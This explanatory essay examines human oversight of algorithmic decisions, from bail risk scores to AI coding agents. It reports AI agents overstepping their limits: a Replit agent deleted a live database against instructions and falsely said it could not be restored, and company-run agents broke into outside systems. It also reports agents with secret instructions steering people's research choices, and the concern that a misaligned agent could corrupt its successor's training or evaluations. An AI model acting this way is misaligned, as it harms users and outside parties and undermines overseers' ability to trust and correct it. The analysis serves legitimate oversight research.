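Evidence from a simpler task suggests that feedback could help. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that 400 online volunteers predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, close to the 65% of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, published two years later, reported similar results under the same conditions. In those conditions, volunteers learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do. Without that feedback, volunteers did much worse than the algorithms.

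Public pressure doesn't seem to have the same benefit. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, but misconduct rates barely changed.

Judges who did well in the first half of the data tended to do well in the second half too, so the difference between them wasn't just luck. A court could in principle let only its better judges override the score, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best ones reliably, even with hundreds of cases each.

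### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether showing the Public Safety Assessment to the commissioners who set bail improved results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the commissioners moved modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the commissioner had the assessment, compared with 58% without it.

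The change in bail decisions had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The share of defendants with a new crime was 28% with the assessment and 27% without it.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations, that the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in this county and that bail itself had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect reviewer would have had little chance to improve the outcome.

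*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,891 cases from the trial to estimate how the score would have done without a judge. Compared with the judges' decisions, automatically following the score's recommendations would have put more people on cash bail who would have behaved well without it. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers asked to decide from the same facts. They present these results as an illustration of their method because the data were interim.

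This result and Angelova and colleagues' finding seem to conflict because the two comparisons measure different things. In the Dane County hearings without the assessment, commissioners set cash bail in 25% of cases, while following the recommendations would have meant setting it in 36%. A stricter rule usually leads to more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people by risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Dane County result therefore supports letting officials override recommendations that are too strict, but it doesn't show that the officials were better at judging who was risky.

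### When people catch a wrong score

Reviewers are most useful when the software makes a mistake they can see. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

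The staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they had evidence that didn't depend on the faulty score. Reviewers without such evidence are more exposed to automation bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a 2020 experiment in which pathologists used a model to distinguish types of liver cancer. They became more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

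Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group given sound advice scored about 85%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%.

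Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models. As in the off-switch game, a reviewer needs a lower error rate to be useful as the software improves, so results from weaker systems may overstate how much review helps now.

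Newer systems also change which decisions a person sees. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them.

A firm can test whether its overrides help more easily than a court can. The pump firm's manager never learns how the orders she cancels would have turned out, which is the same selection problem as in bail. But she could mark the small orders she wants to cancel and let a random one in five go ahead anyway. If those orders turn out as well as the ones she approved, her overrides aren't helping. The firm can tolerate a few poor castings to learn this, but a court would find it much harder to justify deciding at random who goes to jail.

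### Bias in the score and bias in the override

Critics argue that risk scores repeat past bias. A score meant to predict new crime usually predicts arrests instead, because nobody has a record of every crime. Suppose 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime while awaiting trial, but police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates are then 10% and 5%, and a score that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky.

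Leaving race out of the formula doesn't solve this if prior arrests reflect the same difference in policing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that adding information can also make a score worse, contrary to the common view. In the example, adding people's addresses would make the score better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crimes.

The same problem affects studies of overrides. If a judge releases someone because the police arrest too many people from that person's neighbourhood, the judge will look mistaken if the police arrest that person again. Angelova and colleagues' separate results for missed court dates are less open to this objection, because missed court dates depend less on where the police patrol.

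Overrides can add bias, and even lenient recommendations can widen a racial gap. In 2011 Kentucky, where judges already saw defendants' risk scores, began recommending release without cash bail for defendants who scored below a cutoff. Albright (2023) found that these recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and suggests that judges felt less exposed to blame for a mistake when they followed a recommendation. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and Albright reports that the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew.

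Such a gap can grow even if every judge treats the races alike. Suppose one judge follows 90% of lenient recommendations and another follows 60%. Each sees 100 defendants with the same score. The first judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Altogether, 84% of the white defendants get lenient bail, compared with 66% of the Black defendants.

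Sometimes reviewers do respond differently to the same information for different people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes another 2020 experiment, in which judges read about hypothetical offenders. With a risk estimate added, the chance that a judge would imprison an affluent offender fell from 59.5% to 44.4%, while the chance for a relatively poor offender rose from 45.8% to 61.2%.

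Accuracy and fairness don't have to conflict, though. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer.

### Proving bias from many decisions

A single bail decision seldom reveals bias, because the judge can nearly always give another reason for it. Suppose a judge releases 85% of white defendants and 78% of Black defendants with the same risk score. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of that seven-point gap is almost eight points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The same gap would be twice its standard error with about 240 people in each group, and four times its standard error with 1,000.

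Even a gap that large doesn't prove bias by itself. Defendants with the same score may differ in ways the judge can legitimately consider, or the score may understate the risk for one group. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to compare defendants who would have behaved equally well if released, but they can't observe how those who were jailed would have behaved.

Statistics also can't identify which decisions to undo. If the judge saw 1,000 Black defendants and the whole gap was due to bias, the judge jailed 220 of them instead of 150. The figures can't distinguish the 70 people jailed because of bias from the other 150, so any one of the 220 could show only a 32% chance of being among the 70.

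The U.S. Supreme Court faced this difficulty in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a statistical study of the state's murder cases. After allowing for many other differences, the study found that defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those whose victims were Black. The Court held 5–4 that this did not prove discrimination in his own case.

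A rule that allows override for bias therefore needs either evidence that can be found in a single case or a remedy that covers many cases. Courts reviewing arbitration awards take the first approach. They look for a connection that would give the arbitrator a reason to favour one side, such as the undisclosed consulting fees in *Commonwealth Coatings*. A court that finds a statistical pattern could instead order new hearings for all 220 defendants. That would cost more, but no defendant would have to prove that they were among the 70.

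A firm can get another kind of proof from software by running it again. If the pump firm suspects that its agent favours large foundries, it could give the agent the quotes from a disputed order 200 times, swapping the names of the large and small foundries in half of the runs. If the agent chose the $18,000 quote 96 times out of 100 under the large foundry's name but only 60 times under the small one's, the name clearly affected that order. The firm would still have to check that the agent had no good reason to consider the name, such as a record of late deliveries. It would also need to have kept the original quotes and the same version of the model, since a newer version might choose differently.

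## AI agents at work: what users approve and where agents exceed their authority

A bail judge usually has a few minutes for each decision. According to Anthropic, a programmer who supervises an AI agent may face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. The company's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, so Anthropic has records of their answers.

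### How much users approve without looking

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. In August, the company reported 97%.

Users may approve most commands because most are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they have stopped reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read some requests more closely than others. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found it dangerous.

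To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that has since replaced the prompts by default on most plans blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

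The automated check missed six of the 143 commands that the testers refused. Human review and the automated check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and a programmer protecting her own company's database might review commands more carefully. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the study.

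A check that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this test, so false alarms matter too. In the March tests, the automated check wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic staff sessions. It also let through about nine (17%) of 52 harmful actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier changes. The same difficulty arises in agency law when a manager tells a buyer to get a lathe "whatever it takes". Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

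Experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users interrupt about 5% of the agent's steps and experienced users about 9%. Someone who approves each step in advance has little reason to interrupt, but must watch for trouble once the agent runs on its own. Anthropic found that its own staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have had less to correct.

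Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off. In those sessions, an automated check adds a review of commands where there was none.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. The model rated 6.3% of those with manual approval as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic, the source of all these figures, benefits when customers let its agents run for longer.

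### What people want to decide themselves

People say they want more control over AI agents than they usually exercise. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) surveyed participants at a workshop and interviewed twelve professionals who had worked with AI tools. All three researchers work at SAP, which makes business software. In the survey, 95% of participants wanted a person to confirm every critical business decision before an agent carried it out.

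The interviewees' examples of critical decisions included spending above a set limit and choices with a long-term effect, such as which supplier to use. By that standard, the pump firm should not let its agent choose its regular foundry, though it might let the agent place a single $18,000 order. In the survey, 86% wanted a person to be able to step in, override the agent or switch it off, but only 40% required that a person always be accountable for what the agent does. Respondents may have been setting priorities, but a person who can override an agent without being accountable for the result has less reason to review the agent's decisions carefully.

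Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health or professional work. Respondents wanted more automation if they trusted the agent or expected to save money, and less if they thought they would lose some personal fulfilment. Privacy concerns had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for the other factors.

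In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), participants used an agent rather than imagining what one might do, as those respondents had. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech carried out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

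| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email before they had seen it. High stakes alone don't explain why the email stands out, because submitting the wrong assignment would probably be worse than sending a clumsy email. With the assignment, though, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. Eight students also said they were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

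Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" and conclude that users object to unauthorised action more than to wrong output. The evidence for that is only suggestive. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so poorer output may explain some of the lost trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview, which other agents may not do.

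"Unauthorised" is also a strong word here, because the task was to write and send the email. In legal terms, an agent with those instructions would have had actual authority to send it. The students still wanted to review the message before it was sent. One acknowledged having told the agent to send it, but thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

An agent can offer that last look without asking about everything. Users who want to preview an email will probably read it less carefully if the agent also asks about every file it opens. It would be better to ask rarely, and mainly about actions that reach other people or cannot be undone.

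### When it is too late to check afterwards

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create programs by describing them. According to his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

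If Lemkin had failed to recover the records, he could still have revoked the agent's access or written stricter instructions, but neither would have brought the records back. Overriding an agent after it has acted works only if the damage can be undone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate live databases from those used for development. Like a spending limit built into the pump firm's payment software, this separation works however the agent interprets its instructions.

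Whether to check before or after the act depends on how much of a loss the principal can recover. Suppose that 2% of the pump firm's orders are bad, each bad order costs $5,000 if it stands, and a reviewer catches every bad one. Reviewing takes the same time either way, but reviewing an order before it goes out delays it, at a cost of $15. If the manager reviews it afterwards and cancelling recovers a share *r* of the loss, the firm still loses an average of

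0.02 × $5,000 × (1 − *r*) = $100 × (1 − *r*)

per order. Checking first is better when this exceeds $15, which means when *r* is below 85%. If the foundry accepts free cancellations for two days, the manager can check afterwards. If it pours the metal within the hour, she should check first.

A principal can also make more actions reversible. Claude Code's automated check lets the agent edit files within a project freely because the user can see and undo those edits through the project's version history. Anthropic aims the check at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The check should never approve some of these, such as sending confidential data to an outsider, even if the user asks. To carry out such an action, the user must switch to another mode or run the command personally.

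### Defining the scope before the agent acts

A principal who wants to avoid approving each action can instead approve a set of actions in advance. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call this set a "delegation envelope". An action belongs to it if the action passes four tests, which concern the meaning of the task, the evidence, the procedure and the agent's authority. In symbols,

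*D* = {*a* ∈ *A* : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)},

where *A* is everything the agent could do, *a* is one action, and ∧ means "and". For the pump firm's order of castings, the tests might be these:

| Test | What it asks | The firm's rule |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Is this the task the firm set? | Steel castings of the right grade, delivered within four weeks |
| ε | Does the agent rely on acceptable evidence? | Written quotes less than a week old |
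| π | Did it follow the required method? | Quotes from at least three foundries |
| ι | May it take this action? | No more than $20,000 per order |

Monday's $18,000 order is inside the envelope if the quotes were recent. An order for $26,000 fails the last test, and an $18,000 order based on two quotes fails the third. The agent can act without asking inside the envelope. At the boundary it must ask, and outside the envelope it must refer the matter to a person or do nothing. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks business trips. It may reserve a domestic seat in the same cabin for up to $200 more than the old fare, but it may not buy the ticket.

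Software often can't be sure that an action passes a test. In a second version of the envelope, the agent may act only if it is confident enough that all four tests hold, and the required confidence α rises with the severity of the action, *R*(*a*):

Pr[σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)] ≥ α(*R*(*a*)).

Suppose the agent is 98% sure that it has the right grade of steel, 97% sure that the quotes are current, 99% sure that they come from three separate foundries, and certain of the price. The chance that some test fails is at most 2 + 3 + 1 = 6%, so the chance that all four pass is between 94% and 97%. The agent may place the order if the threshold is 90%, but must ask if the order is important enough to require 99%. As in the off-switch game, this method works only if the agent's confidence is justified.

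An agent can also break a rule through a series of actions that each pass when tested alone, such as splitting a purchase to stay under its limit. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a test for the whole sequence, which could also stop the same agent from both preparing and approving a payment.

The envelope works well for two of the four grounds for override, excess of authority and procedural defects, because the firm can check for both before the order goes out. It works less well for fraud, since a good forgery will pass the evidence test. It has no separate test for bias, and an agent that always prefers large foundries could place every order inside the envelope, so the firm would still need to review many orders afterwards to find the bias.

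Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company, propose the envelope but report no experiment with it. They suggest testing it by changing one condition at a time, such as making a price list out of date, and comparing agents that have clear rules with agents that only have more time to reason. Because an agent that asks about everything is safe but useless, they would count needless requests for approval as well as unauthorised actions.

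*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the 2026 framework by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers longer chains in which one agent passes parts of a task to others. Before delegating, an agent should consider how critical the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether the effects are reversible. If nobody could verify the result, the agent should divide the task into parts until someone can check each one. It should also give the next agent only the permissions that agent needs, so one that collects quotes for the pump firm could not sign an order.

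Nobody has tested that framework as a whole, and its main assumption is that tasks can be divided in this way. A laboratory can verify the strength of a casting, but nobody can verify today whether a foundry will still be a good supplier in five years, however finely the firm divides the question. Parts that pass their own checks may also fit together badly. One agent might find the cheapest foundry and another the cheapest carrier, and the castings could still arrive a week late.

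### Agents that went outside their scope in 2026

Agents sometimes exceed their authority through ordinary misunderstandings. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic calls such agents overeager because they try to do what the user wants but take steps the user never agreed to.

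Other breaches were far more serious. Company disclosures and press reports listed by Pistillo and colleagues describe agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. The companies themselves, not their customers, were running these agents. In September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's systems had interfered with US government websites, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

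Overriding the agent is a poor remedy for acts like these. The developer can stop the agent and help repair the damage, but it can't undo the fact that the agent accessed private data. The affected organisations had not delegated anything to the agent, so the developer could not put things right with them by approving the agent's acts afterwards.

Even revoking an agent's authority can be slow. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A system that stops the agent automatically would be faster, but it would interrupt some legitimate work.

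### Which decisions AI companies keep for people

AI companies also use agents to develop new AI models, and may eventually let them decide how to do so. In a November 2026 paper, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research discuss this process, which they call "handoff". They fear that a misaligned agent could pass on its misalignment by influencing its successor's training or the tests meant to reveal the successor's faults. They base their argument on companies' current inability to reliably tell an aligned agent from a misaligned one, so it holds even if no agent has done this yet.

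Agents now do much of the work and most of the first review, while people still make the most important decisions. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the agent did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised it and approved the result.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they will always reserve for people. They suggest decisions such as approving a large training run, releasing a model, using a new model inside the company, and weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but had not specified which ones when the paper appeared. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

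Requiring a person to approve a decision doesn't ensure that the person really makes it. The paper cites a trial by Anthropic researchers in which AI agents advised people on research choices. Each agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much of this was due to the agents depends on how often people would have chosen that option anyway.

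Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws to see whether reviewers catch them. American airport security already does this by showing screeners images of fictitious weapons, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the testers already know. Apollo has used the same method to test Anthropic's automated check. After Anthropic made changes in response, the share of planted attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. But no AI company has published a comparable test of the people who review what such systems flag.

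The paper suggests two measures. The first is the share of flaws planted anywhere in the agents' work that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. At Anthropic, this measure would mostly test the monitors. People there read about 50 records a week out of an estimated 50 to 100 million, so a flaw planted at random would almost never reach a person unless a monitor had flagged it. To learn how well the reviewers catch flaws, the company would also have to plant some in the records they read.

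The number of reviewers matters as well as their skill. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 records a week, they would need almost two years to review them all. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but the company would have to show how much faster.

The second measure is how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals on reserved decisions. A committee that rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the company would also have to include sound proposals and count how many the committee rejected.

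Large training runs and releases are also too rare to provide much data. If a committee saw 20 flawed proposals and rejected 18, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, which would inflate the measured rate. A company could collect more evidence by giving old proposals, some with planted flaws, to qualified staff who had not worked on them.
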